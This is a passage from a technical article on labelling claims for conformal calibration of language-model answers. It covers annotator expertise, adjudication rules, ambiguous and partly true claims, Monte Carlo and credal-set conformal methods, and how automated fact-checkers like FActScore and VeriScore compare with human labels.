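Experts are less likely to believe a fluent falsehood in their own field, but their own expectations can affect their labels. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared near-experts with people who had deep expertise in the subject of an answer. The deep experts agreed with an automated judge more often on one measure (54.7% against 43.3%), but less often on whether the answer cited enough of the relevant literature. The study's explanation is that deep experts have more specific ideas about how much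 support a claim needs. In a calibration set, they may reject claims that a generalist would accept from the same page. They may also accept a claim because they know it is true, even if the reference doesn't mention it. That helps a patient who wants to know whether the claim is true, but it breaks the rule that the label reports what the reference supports.

Authors, freelancers and experts therefore suit different calibration sets. A freelancer with an encyclopedia can label dates and job titles about as well as anyone, if the pay allows enough time to check more than one page. Steps in a mathematical solution need a labeller who can do the mathematics, as Mohri and Hashimoto could, and a search engine is little help. For medical evidence, hiring non-specialists to label the calibration set would be cheaper, but it would be hard to say what the stated probability meant.

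### Guidelines and adjudication

Annotation guidelines determine some labels in advance. Niwa and colleagues told annotators to label a claim that something has not happened as supported if none of the collected pages mentioned the event. For example, the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat for April 2024 counted as supported if no page mentioned such an announcement. An annotator who required a passage stating the claim would have rejected it, so the rule changes the calibration label of every such claim from incorrect to correct.

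Instructions can also raise agreement between annotators without making them more accurate. In *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for which two people labelled 511 claims, a neutral label caused most of the disagreements. The final version allowed only "correct" and "incorrect", so annotators had to choose one even for doubtful claims.

Adjudication, which combines several annotators' judgments into one label, can matter as much as who the annotators are. When some of Niwa and colleagues' annotators marked a claim as supported and others found too little information, the final label was "supported", even if only one of the three had chosen it, because that annotator had produced evidence and the others had not. Majority voting applied only when some annotators chose "supported" and others "refuted". Automatic rules like these decided 98% of the factuality labels, and two further annotators discussed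 the rest.

Suppose each of three annotators, working independently, finds the evidence for a supported claim 70% of the time and misreads a page as support for an unsupported claim 5% of the time. If one annotator's support is enough to accept a claim, they accept 97% of supported claims and 14% of unsupported ones. Under a majority vote, they accept 78% of supported claims and less than 1% of unsupported ones.

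The one-supporter rule makes sense for a benchmark that has to judge fact-checkers fairly, since the benchmark would otherwise penalise a fact-checker for finding a page that annotators missed. For conformal calibration, the majority vote is safer because false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. Niwa and colleagues reduced the risk of misreading by making annotators record the page and passage behind each verdict, so someone else can check it.

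Two new annotators relabelled a sample of 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators saw the same passage that the original judgment had used, so the check tested whether people read a passage in the same way and could not show if the first group had missed a better page.

In Jung and colleagues' study, a larger share of claims needed adjudication, since the two physicians disagreed on about three in ten. A third doctor worked independently, and the outcome became the consensus label. A different third doctor might have produced a different consensus on those claims, and that one person's judgment would influence every later answer through a threshold calibrated on the labels.

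## Disagreement, ambiguity and partly true claims

When the two physicians in Jung and colleagues' study gave a claim different labels, one may have misread the review, or both may have read it carefully and judged the claim differently. Pointing to the relevant passage will correct a misreading. If both read the review carefully, more checking won't help, and whoever builds the calibration set has to settle the label some other way.

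### How much disagreement is error

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) reports figures on both annotation error and disagreement. Crowd workers rewrote about 11,000 yes-or-no search queries as claims, then judged whether each section of a Wikipedia article supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The researchers reviewed some 12,500 of these judgments and found that workers had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them, not counting cases where the reviewers merely held a different opinion. Workers agreed fully on 63,201 sections but disagreed on up to 37,392 others, or as much as 37% of the total.

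Some of this disagreement does not affect calibration, because "refuted" and "neutral" both count as incorrect. That covers 10,778 disputes. Another 20,366 were between "supported" and "neutral", and 6,248 were between "supported" and "refuted", so about 70% of the disputes would change a calibration label. However, these are judgments about single sections, and a clear passage elsewhere in the article could still settle the claim.

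A more recent audit, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), separates labeling mistakes from ambiguity example by example. It combined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a statement that the document may or may not support. Four language models judged every example. When a model contradicted the published label and three automated judges approved its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the example by hand. They called the published label a mistake if both found the model's reasoning correct and nothing in the example debatable.

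Of the 344 examples the team examined, 117 were mislabelled (6.7% of the whole collection), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and in the remaining 68 the model was wrong. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of cases, so the team rechecked many of the disagreements to remove slips before calling anything ambiguous.

Both percentages are lower limits. Human readers never saw examples where all four models agreed with a wrong label, and the team had already used a language model to discard statements that were too unclear to check, which removed about 42% of the original examples. If 9.1% of claims in a calibration set were ambiguous, and ambiguous claims occurred independently, an answer with 34 claims would contain about three ambiguous claims on average, and about one such answer in 25 would contain none.

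Annotators often know when a claim is hard to judge. *VeriTrail* (2025) studies how to trace unsupported claims back through a chain of model outputs. Agreement between its annotators, measured by alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa), fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure. Giving annotators an "unsure" box to mark is therefore an easy way to find the claims that need a second look.

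### Claims without a clean verdict

Opinions are the most familiar difficulty. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Arbore describes him as a "noted historian". An encyclopedia can confirm that he wrote history, but how many readers a historian needs to be "noted" is a matter of opinion.

People can disagree about whether a statement is an opinion or a factual error. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), a paper on fact-checking scientific peer reviews, two of the researchers read 178 review comments that experts had already judged incorrect and decided whether each one got a fact about the reviewed paper wrong or only made a poor judgment. They disagreed on 38 comments. In 17 of these, one chose "factual" and the other "judgment". The other 21 involved the label "unclear".

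An unverifiable claim is true or false, but nobody can find out which. For example, no record is likely to show whether Lincoln whistled on his way to school. Other claims can't be checked because words are missing. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing indicates what "this" refers to. *R2VC* (2026), which describes an automated fact-checking system, puts claims that lack a referent or a time frame in a separate error category because neither "supported" nor "refuted" would be justified. The previous sentence of the answer may supply the missing words, but more context would not help verify the claim about Lincoln.

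When a claim is vague, labelers can understand the evidence correctly and still disagree about whether it supports the claim. One of Thorne and colleagues' claims is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to Wikipedia, the sweet kind has added sweet basil. A labeler who takes "the same" literally will reject the claim, while one who thinks about what a shopper wants to know may accept it.

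Seo and colleagues sorted their ambiguous examples by main cause. In 38% the document gave incomplete or indirect information, and in 30% the wording had several reasonable readings. A further 20% depended on outside knowledge. In one of these, a reader had to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United to accept the statement. Another 10% came from questions of numerical precision, such as whether 1000.3 in the document supports 1000 in the statement.

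Claims can also be true in one place or year and false in another. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, though it was true in several American states in the 1970s. In Thorne and colleagues' data, 15% of claims had both a supporting and a refuting section, typically because the answer depended on place or time. A labeler who sees the user's question can often tell which country is meant. The intended date is harder to work out, as with the company whose chief executive has changed since 2019.

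Mathematical reasoning raises a different difficulty, because a step can follow correctly from a wrong one. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a model has to find the sum of two unknown coordinates, p and q. It correctly finds that p is 8 but gets −16.5 for q instead of −21.5. Its last step correctly adds 8 and −16.5 to get −8.5, which is the wrong answer. A labeler who checks the inference will accept this step, while one who checks the result will reject it.

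The study answers this by defining correctness for an ordered list of steps. A list is coherently factual if every step is deducible from the steps before it, the question and the ground truth. The list above fails because its value of q is wrong. If the filter deletes that value and keeps the sum, the list still fails, because nothing that remains leads to −8.5. Even a list of true steps can fail. In the same example, the earlier method deletes a true expression for the slope but keeps the next step, which begins "Setting these equal" and refers to something the reader can't see.

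Under this definition, one label per claim isn't enough. Whether a step passes depends on which other steps the filter keeps, so the labeler has to judge lists of steps. A true step that the model derived from a false one is even harder to label. The study treats such a step as a flaw in the solution, and its filter uses a graph of the dependencies between steps so that it can't keep the true step without the false one.

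Disagreement is still possible here. The study leaves "deducible" undefined because it is "both subjective and context-sensitive". A step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The ground truth also depends on the question. A solution may normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it.

### From several verdicts to two

Calibration needs a yes or a no for each claim, so a labelling scheme with more than two verdicts needs a rule for merging them. *VeriTrail* merged "at least one part is refuted" with "insufficient evidence" and dropped every label where the annotator didn't understand the claim. Those dropped labels made up 1.6% of the total, and "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution" made up another 1.6%. Dropping claims from a calibration set is a problem, though, because similar claims will appear in new answers and the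 calibration set will have no labels for them.

Mohri and Hashimoto counted opinions as correct. This can be justified because the filter exists to remove falsehoods, and an opinion such as "noted historian" isn't false. But a user who reads that there is an 80% probability that every remaining claim is correct may think the opinions have been verified too. Some opinions also include factual claims. "Widely regarded as the best treatment" sounds like a judgment, but it is wrong if most doctors prefer something else.

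Rejecting unverifiable claims, as Mohri and Hashimoto also did, is cautious because some of them are false. But the true claims that are rejected count as incorrect, so they can raise r, the highest score among an answer's incorrect claims.

Rejecting more claims during annotation can only make the filter stricter, so researchers can calibrate under a strict rule and a lenient one and report both thresholds. They need to keep the original four labels to do this, because those can't be recovered from the merged ones.

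PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates statements on a six-level scale: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. This scale can be split in two at five places. Suppose an answer contains claims rated Mostly True (with a score of 0.92), Half True (0.81), Mostly False (0.66) and False (0.45), and all its other claims are rated True.

| Ratings that count as correct | r for this answer |
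|---|---|
| True only | 0.92 |
| Mostly True or better | 0.81 |
| Half True or better | 0.66 |
| Mostly False or better | 0.45 |
| Everything except Pants on Fire | lowest possible |

Few people would defend the last two cut-offs, but the other three are reasonable. The theorem holds for each of them, and the user sees the same stated probability in each case, but its meaning depends on the cut-off.

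Another option is to keep all six ratings and predict a set of them, which avoids the cut-off. Nechita (2026) did this for more than 10,000 PolitiFact claims in *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*. Without the fact-checkers' own article as evidence, the sets at the 90% level usually contained both true and false ratings, so they didn't settle whether the claim was true or false.

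### Splitting a partly true claim

Another way to handle a partly true claim is to split it. "Lincoln, born in Idaho, was the 16th president" is incorrect as a single claim because the reference doesn't support all of it. Splitting it gives one correct claim, "Lincoln was the 16th president", and one incorrect claim, "Lincoln was born in Idaho".

Splitting a partly true claim lets the filter delete the false part and keep the true part. Suppose the combined claim about Lincoln scores 0.33, while its two parts score 0.97 for the presidency and 0.35 for the birthplace. With a threshold of 0.71, the filter deletes the whole combined claim. After splitting, it deletes only the birthplace, and the user still learns that Lincoln was the 16th president.

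Whether splitting also lowers r depends on the scores. If they behave like probabilities, a combined claim can't score higher than either of its parts, so the false part scores at least as high as the whole did. In the example, r rises from 0.33 to 0.35 if the answer has no other errors. Scores from language models don't always follow this rule. If a model's score depends mainly on the familiar half of the sentence, the combined claim might get 0.80, and splitting would then lower r from 0.80 to 0.35.

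Mohri and Hashimoto say that there is no agreed method for splitting an answer into claims. They raise this about a variant of their guarantee that lets a chosen fraction of the retained claims be wrong. Under this variant, an answer with one true and one false claim is half correct, but it becomes three-quarters correct if the splitter divides the true claim into three. When no retained claim may be wrong, dividing the true claim doesn't change the result, because one false claim makes the whole answer incorrect.

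If a claim is split into pieces that are too small, they lose the context needed to check them, such as what "this" refers to. Some partly true claims also have no false piece to separate, because the problem is what they leave out. "The company cut its emissions by a fifth" may be accurate but omit that the company sold its dirtiest factory. PolitiFact uses Half True for statements that omit important details in this way.

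### Three annotators and one answer

If several people label each claim, their votes also have to become a single label. Suppose three annotators judge an answer with five claims:

| Confidence score | Annotators who accept | Unanimity needed | Majority needed | One vote enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.88 | 2 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| 0.80 | 3 | correct | correct | correct |
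| 0.74 | 1 | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| 0.60 | 0 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| **r** | | **0.88** | **0.74** | **0.60** |

To see the effect on the threshold, put this answer into the nine-answer calibration set from the first section, in place of the one whose r was 0.71. For a stated probability of 80%, the threshold is still the eighth smallest value. It is 0.88 if acceptance must be unanimous, 0.74 by majority and 0.63 if one vote is enough. (In the last case this answer's 0.60 falls to seventh place, and the eighth value belongs to another answer.)

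The new answer in that example had claims scoring 0.95, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.40. The user would see one claim under unanimity, three under a majority and four if one vote is enough, with "80%" attached each time. These differences come from changing the rule for only one calibration answer. In practice the rule would apply to all nine, so the other values could change too.

The 80% means something different under each of the three thresholds. Under unanimity, it is the probability that three such annotators would all accept everything the user sees. Under a majority rule, it is the probability that no retained claim would lose a vote, which can hide a lot of dissent. If an answer keeps three claims and a third of readers would reject each one, every claim passes the vote. But if readers' objections to the three claims are independent, about 70% of readers would reject at least one.

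### Drawing labels from the annotators

A majority vote gives the same label for a 51–49 split as for full agreement. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) proposed keeping the split and calibrating on it. They worked on classification, where conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with probability 1 − α. Their main case was diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, where dermatologists often disagree and further opinions don't bring them closer to agreement.

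Their method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces the voted label with random draws:

1. For each of the n calibration examples, turn the experts' annotations into a probability for each class. If seven of ten experts choose eczema, eczema gets 0.7.
2. Draw m labels for each example at random with these probabilities.
3. Collect the scores that the classifier gave to the m × n drawn labels, with higher scores for more plausible labels. Take as the threshold the score in position ⌊αm(n + 1)⌋ − m + 1, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean "round down".
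4. For a new example, return every class that scores at or above the threshold.

With one label drawn per calibration example (m = 1), the guarantee is the usual 1 − α because the calibration examples remain exchangeable with the new one. However, the result then depends heavily on which labels were drawn. Drawing more labels per example makes the result more stable, but it breaks exchangeability because each calibration example now appears several times and the new example only once.

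When m is 2 or more, Stutz and colleagues prove only that coverage is at least 1 − 2α. Each round of draws gives a valid p-value for the new example's label, meaning a number that is at most α with probability at most α. The average of several dependent p-values may not have this property, but twice the average does, which is why the guarantee has 2α instead of α. In their experiments, coverage stayed close to 1 − α.

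Another version of the method sets aside some of the calibration data to estimate the actual distribution of the averages. It guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ) for a small δ that the user chooses, provided that the data set aside are drawn independently. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee is 80% for one draw, 60% for several draws and 79.2% for several draws with the extra split. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reaches 1 − α with several draws and without the extra split by replacing p-values with e-values, a related measure of evidence that remains valid after averaging.

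On the skin images, calibrating on voted labels gave very different results from calibrating on drawn ones. With thresholds calibrated on voted labels for 73% coverage, the prediction sets covered only 62% of the dermatologists' opinion on average. One set left out melanoma, which the experts had listed. Monte Carlo calibration brought average coverage back to 73%, but the typical set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

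Models that judge whether one text implies another, as a reference might imply a claim, have a similar problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested two such models on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each. After a standard adjustment of their confidence, the models were still overconfident relative to the full distribution of human judgments. Methods that used this distribution corrected much of the overconfidence.

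The single-draw version of Stutz and colleagues' method can also be applied to claims, although they didn't filter text. This means choosing one of the annotators of each calibration answer at random and using all of that person's labels. A randomly chosen annotator would then accept every retained claim with probability at least 1 − α.

Each draw should select one annotator and use all of that person's labels, because r is a maximum and so depends on which labels occur together. In the five-claim example, suppose annotator A accepts the claims at 0.88 and 0.74, B accepts only the one at 0.88, and C accepts neither. Drawing an annotator gives an r of 0.60, 0.74 or 0.88 with probability 1/3 each. Drawing a label for each claim separately gives 0.60 with probability 2/9, 0.74 with 4/9 and 0.88 with 3/9. These probabilities differ because separate draws can combine labels from different annotators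 into a set that none of them gave.

Random draws are the wrong way to handle plain mistakes. If C rejected a claim only because C missed a page, a third of the draws will repeat the error, whereas a majority vote would have removed it. It therefore makes sense to correct the mistakes that careful checking can find, as Seo and colleagues did, and to draw labels at random only for the disagreement that remains.

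Some of the remaining disagreement may come from ambiguous sentences. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) collected 1,645 examples, many of them ambiguous, for testing whether one sentence implies another. Four annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether the first sentence implied the second, 0.62 on whether it contradicted it and only 0.44 on whether it did neither. The study found that individual annotators can recognise the ambiguity, and that it explains much of the variation in labels. It therefore disputes the common practice of treating this variation as differences of opinion.

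If that is right, wording a claim more clearly would often help more than collecting a hundred votes on it. "The legal drinking age in the UK is 18" doesn't need a panel of labelers. But the labels have to describe the claims that users will see. If labelers silently rewrite unclear calibration claims and the deployed system shows users claims that haven't been rewritten, the calibration claims and the new ones no longer follow the same rule. The rewriting has to be part of the step that splits answers into claims, so that it applies to every answer.

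### Predicting how opinion divides

Another option is to predict the division of opinion itself. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) gives each example a probability distribution over the possible labels. Its method returns a set of candidate distributions, called a credal set, that contains the example's own distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

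With only two labels, a distribution is a single number, the share of people who would accept the claim, and a credal set can be an interval. An interval from 45% to 55% means the model predicts, with little uncertainty, that people would be split about evenly. An interval from 5% to 95% means the model's prediction is too uncertain to show whether most people would accept the claim. A single confidence score of 0.5 could represent either case. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) presents distinguishing these cases as the main attraction of the approach. It also uses credal sets to produce smaller sets of labels than an earlier method based on the same idea.

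Javanmardi and colleagues tested their method on 3,113 ChaosNLI examples, using 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. Average coverage over ten random splits met or exceeded the target.

The guarantee covers only the shares computed from the annotators, and a share computed from a few people is a rough estimate of what people in general would say. Javanmardi and colleagues extend the guarantee to the true distribution if, with probability 1 − δ, the estimation error changes an example's score by less than some ε. This requires calibrating at the stricter level (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and widening the threshold by ε. They describe how to choose ε and δ for practical problems as an open question. In their simulations, the sets covered the true distribution almost everywhere without this correction, but they were larger when each example had fewer annotators. Caprio and colleagues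 note that the guarantee also assumes the same annotators label the calibration data and the new example.

To filter an answer using credal sets, someone still has to decide what share of acceptance is high enough for a claim to count as correct. This is the same cut-off problem as with PolitiFact's six levels, but on a continuous scale. Collecting enough opinions is also expensive. A hundred labels for each of the 1,700 claims in a fifty-answer calibration set would cost about $20,000 at the rate Min and colleagues paid their freelancers, and $425,000 at the rate for Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators.

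## Automated fact-checkers as labelers

Even one careful human label per claim costs thousands of dollars for a fifty-answer calibration set, so many researchers use programs to assign the labels. The three main designs differ in where they get their evidence. An entailment model compares each claim with a supplied reference, a retrieval-based checker looks up passages in a fixed source such as Wikipedia, and a search-based checker writes its own web queries.

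A claim from Min and colleagues' biographies can illustrate all three. The claim, generated by a language model, is that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. According to the English Wikipedia, he is a Canadian architect, and the human label for the claim is "Not-supported".

### Splitting the answer

Suppose a biography of Samuel Oboh contains the sentence "He is a Nigerian architect." A language model has to split it into "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" and "Samuel Oboh is an architect" before a checker can judge it. If the model writes "He is Nigerian" instead, the checker has no way to identify who "he" is.

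Automatic splitting of answers into claims is also unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the answers of several language models with VeriScore, a search-based checker that extracts its own claims. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. VeriScore also extracted bare song titles as claims from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported.

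A fact-checker that extracts its own list of claims can't label the filter's claims unless the user turns off the extraction step or has the filter use the checker's list.

### An entailment model with a cut-off

An entailment model takes the reference and the claim as input and returns a support score, for example a number between 0 and 1. The checker labels the claim correct if the score is at least a cut-off, called β in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*.

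If the reference contains only the sentence about a Canadian architect, the score for "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" should be close to 0. The sentence doesn't imply the claim, though it doesn't rule it out either, because a person can hold two citizenships. If the reference also mentions a degree from a Nigerian university, the score might rise to 0.4, and the claim would be labeled correct with β at 0.3 and incorrect with β at 0.5.

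This design has no retrieval step that could fail, but any gap, mistake or outdated fact in the reference carries over into the labels. The model can also misread the text, especially when a claim depends on two sentences that are far apart.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) examined automatic metrics that check claims against a single document. The metrics misestimated the overall accuracy of the systems they rated, and did so inconsistently, so a single correction wouldn't fix them all. The paper also cites earlier work that traced many errors by such metrics to human labelers having seen material that the metrics were not given. A metric may then have read its text correctly and still disagree with the human label.

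### A language model with passages from Wikipedia

Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator of FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. The estimator labels each claim in four steps.

1. InstructGPT splits the biography into claims.
2. A retrieval program selects five passages from the person's Wikipedia article, each at most 256 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
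3. The estimator puts the passages and the claim into a prompt, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. A second language model answers. If its probabilities are available, the estimator takes whichever of the two words is more likely. Otherwise it reads the word that the model writes.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the same division into generating claims and validating them.

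With a small LLaMA model in step 4, the estimator accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although a Wikipedia passage describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute this error to a bias that links names to nationalities. They reduced such errors by adding a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given text from the source. The combined estimator accepts a claim only if it passes the first test and the average likelihood is high enough.

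The prompt also matters. In one variant, the model turned "Samuel Oboh is an architect" into the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and looked for the answer. It found "Vice President", which is also correct, but the program rejected the true claim because the words didn't match. Asking directly whether the claim was true or false worked better.

Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by the version that used ChatGPT in step 4, and most arose before the final judgment. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five, other passages distracted the model, and in two, the claim made no sense out of context. In one case, ChatGPT had the right passage but misjudged it, and in the last, the human label was wrong.

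The estimator searches only the person's own article, so it could never find the evidence for Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job, which a human annotator overlooked.

### How accurate was the FActScore estimator?

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but this is the error in the overall score. If people find that a source supports 58.3% of a model's claims and the estimator gives 58.7%, the error rate is 0.4 points, no matter how many individual labels are wrong.

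To measure individual labels they used F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the checker's rejections that people also rejected, and recall is the share of people's rejections that the checker found. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either share is low. The results for biographies written by ChatGPT show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Estimator | Claims it accepts (people: 58.3%) | Error in the overall score | F1 for rejected claims |
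|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B without passages | 50.5% | 7.8 points | 52.2 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages | 75.4% | 17.1 points | 61.9 |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and word test | 58.7% | 0.4 points | 70.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 90.1% | 31.7 points | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 65.1% | 6.8 points | 80.2 |

The LLaMA version with the word test rejects almost exactly as many claims as people do, so its precision and recall must both be about 70%. People reject about 42 of every 100 claims. The estimator accepts about 12 of these 42 and rejects about 12 of the 58 that people accept. These errors cancel in the overall score, which is nearly perfect even though about a quarter of the labels are wrong.

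By the same arithmetic, ChatGPT with passages makes about 11 false acceptances and 4 false rejections per 100 claims. These counts are approximate because the overall score averages over biographies, while F1 pools the claims. It makes far fewer errors in total, but its overall score is worse because its errors are mostly false acceptances. For calibration, the two are about equally risky because they make about the same number of false acceptances.

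The figure below 2% also depends on choosing the best version for each model. The combined LLaMA estimator did well on InstructGPT and ChatGPT but was 9.9 points off on PerplexityAI, where other versions were within a point. Choosing the best version required the human labels that the estimator was meant to replace.

### A language model that searches the web

Wikipedia doesn't cover everything, so later checkers search the whole web. The best-known early example is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Amatya and colleagues, SAFE first extracts claims, rewrites them to resolve vague references, and removes those that aren't relevant to the question. A language model then writes search queries for each remaining claim, reads the results, and decides whether they support it.

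For the claim about Oboh, the rewriting stage would replace "he" with the full name, and the relevance check should keep the claim because nationality belongs in a biography. The model might then search for "Samuel Oboh architect nationality". If the results include only his Wikipedia article, the model should reject the claim. If they include an interview about his childhood in Nigeria, the model might accept it. The results could also be about a different Samuel Oboh, or include a page that copied the claim from a language model.

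Song and colleagues, who developed VeriScore, argue that SAFE's relevance check, which runs before the search, removes many claims that could have been checked. In calibration, a removed claim has no label, although a user could still see such a claim in a new answer. VeriScore skips the relevance check. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, uses the neighbouring sentences to fill in names, and compares each claim with ten search results.

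When VeriScore finds no support for a true claim, it gives the claim the same label as a false one. Its labels therefore depend on the search results, and running it again later with the same prompt and model can produce different labels.

### Current checkers against human labels

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore in October 2026. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed on 78% of claims (kappa 0.50), and both thought 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims.

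VeriScore's errors were mostly false rejections. The annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Among the 203 claims on which they agreed, that is about 4 false acceptances and 28 false rejections. For calibration, false rejections are less harmful than false acceptances, but the 97% excludes the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The annotators also judged each claim only from the search results they were given, so they could not catch a false claim that a mistaken web page supported.

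The balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections changed with the evidence. Amatya and colleagues reran the same verifier on the biography claims, replacing the web evidence with short extracts from the person's Wikipedia article. For the untrained base model, the average share of supported claims per answer fell from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, although the retrieval program may have missed the right extract for some claims. The annotators confirmed 76% of the acceptances based on Wikipedia and 78% of the rejections. About one acceptance in four was wrong, compared with one in 33 with web evidence.

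Niwa and colleagues tested six language models on the Japanese claims that their annotators had labelled. Two were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and four were open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each had to label 1,738 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for the three labels, with 1 as a perfect score:

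| Evidence given to the model | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| The passage that the annotators cited | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| A long extract from the cited page | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Extracts from up to ten candidate pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

The small open models did nearly as well as the commercial ones when given the deciding passage, but fell behind when they had to find it among several pages. A test that supplies the passage is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will label claims on its own. Even the test in the last row is easier than real use, because Niwa and colleagues made sure the extracts included the cited passage.

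Macro-F1 also penalises a model for confusing "refuted" with "not enough information", although calibration would treat them as the same label. The commercial models would score somewhat better on the two labels that calibration uses.

Giving a model more context can make its labels less accurate. When Niwa and colleagues also showed the models the original question and the full answer, LLM-jp-4, an open model, labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even though the prompt told it to judge only the claim. People had found support for about 53% of the claims, so the model must have falsely accepted at least 39% of all the claims. It apparently treated the answer as evidence for its own claims. If a biography calls Oboh "the Nigerian architect" twice, such a checker could use one mention to confirm the other. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost much less accuracy, but neither gained any.

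The commercial models were also less accurate on the most important claims, those that directly answered the question. Given a long extract from the cited page, Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of these claims and 77% of supplementary ones. GPT-5.1 was right on 71% and 75%, a gap small enough to be chance.

### Who settles the disagreements

When a checker and a human label disagree, the human label may be the wrong one. Wei and colleagues therefore compared SAFE with crowd workers and had a sample of the disagreements judged again. *DeepFact* (2026) used a similar procedure to evaluate its own automated verifier, which disagreed with the published label on 90 of 200 claims from the ExpertQA dataset. The researchers judged that 14 of the 90 were not checkable, for example because they were generic advice. Experts then labelled 30 of the others blind, with access to search engines and language models,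 and agreed with the verifier on 28.

If those 30 are typical, the verifier was right in about 71 of the 76 remaining disagreements, and its accuracy on the checkable claims rises from 59% to about 97%. That calculation assumes that all 110 labels on which the verifier and the dataset agreed were correct, but the experts didn't check any of them. A false claim that both the original annotator and the verifier accepted would count as a success for the verifier.

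Blind experts are more convincing judges of a system's disagreements than its developers, who know which outcome would help them. But experts who consult a language model may repeat the mistakes of the verifier, which is also built on one.

Seo and colleagues found the checker at fault in a fifth of the disagreements they examined. They looked only at cases where three automated judges had approved the checker's reasoning, so this figure understates how often the checker is wrong.

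*CAAFC* (2026) compared language models with three human annotators on claims where all the models gave the same verdict. The kappa between the models' shared verdicts and the annotators' majority vote was 0.946, much higher than for VeriScore. Part of the difference probably comes from the selection, since models tend to agree on easy claims. A calibration set also has to include the claims on which the models disagree.

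### What evidence adds: the PolitiFact experiments

Nechita built prediction sets for more than 10,000 PolitiFact claims, and these sets also measure the value of evidence. Nechita gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the six ratings as multiple-choice options, and their confidence in each option determined the set.

The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. A fact-checker can conclude that a claim is false if its set contains only "False" and "Pants on Fire", but can conclude very little if the set runs from "Mostly True" to "False". Without evidence, the sets typically mixed true and false ratings. When the models were given PolitiFact's article on the claim, the sets became small enough to help a human fact-checker.

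Larger models have shown a similar dependence on evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Without search or other evidence, standard models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's six ratings, and models that reason at length before answering did little better. With a few summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best models reached about 0.9. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may know more about these claims without being given evidence.

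However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was almost always among those retrieved, so the models mainly had to find it and copy its rating. The web-search results have a similar problem. Search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50, but 46% of its fact-checks linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim. Google's Gemini models rarely cited any page, and they did worse with search than without it.

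Most claims in a language model's answer have no professional fact-check that settles them, so a labeler has to assemble evidence from pages written for other purposes, as Niwa and colleagues' annotators did. Commercial models scored about 0.7 on those claims with several pages as evidence. That is probably a better guide to labelling ordinary claims than the 0.9 on PolitiFact, though the two tests use different labels.

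### The case for automated labels

Automated labels are much cheaper than human ones. Min and colleagues ran their estimator on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to label by hand even at their low rate of $4 each. At the rate for Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators, labeling each claim once in 500 answers of 34 claims each would cost $42,500. A larger calibration set gives a steadier threshold, but few research groups could pay that much for one.

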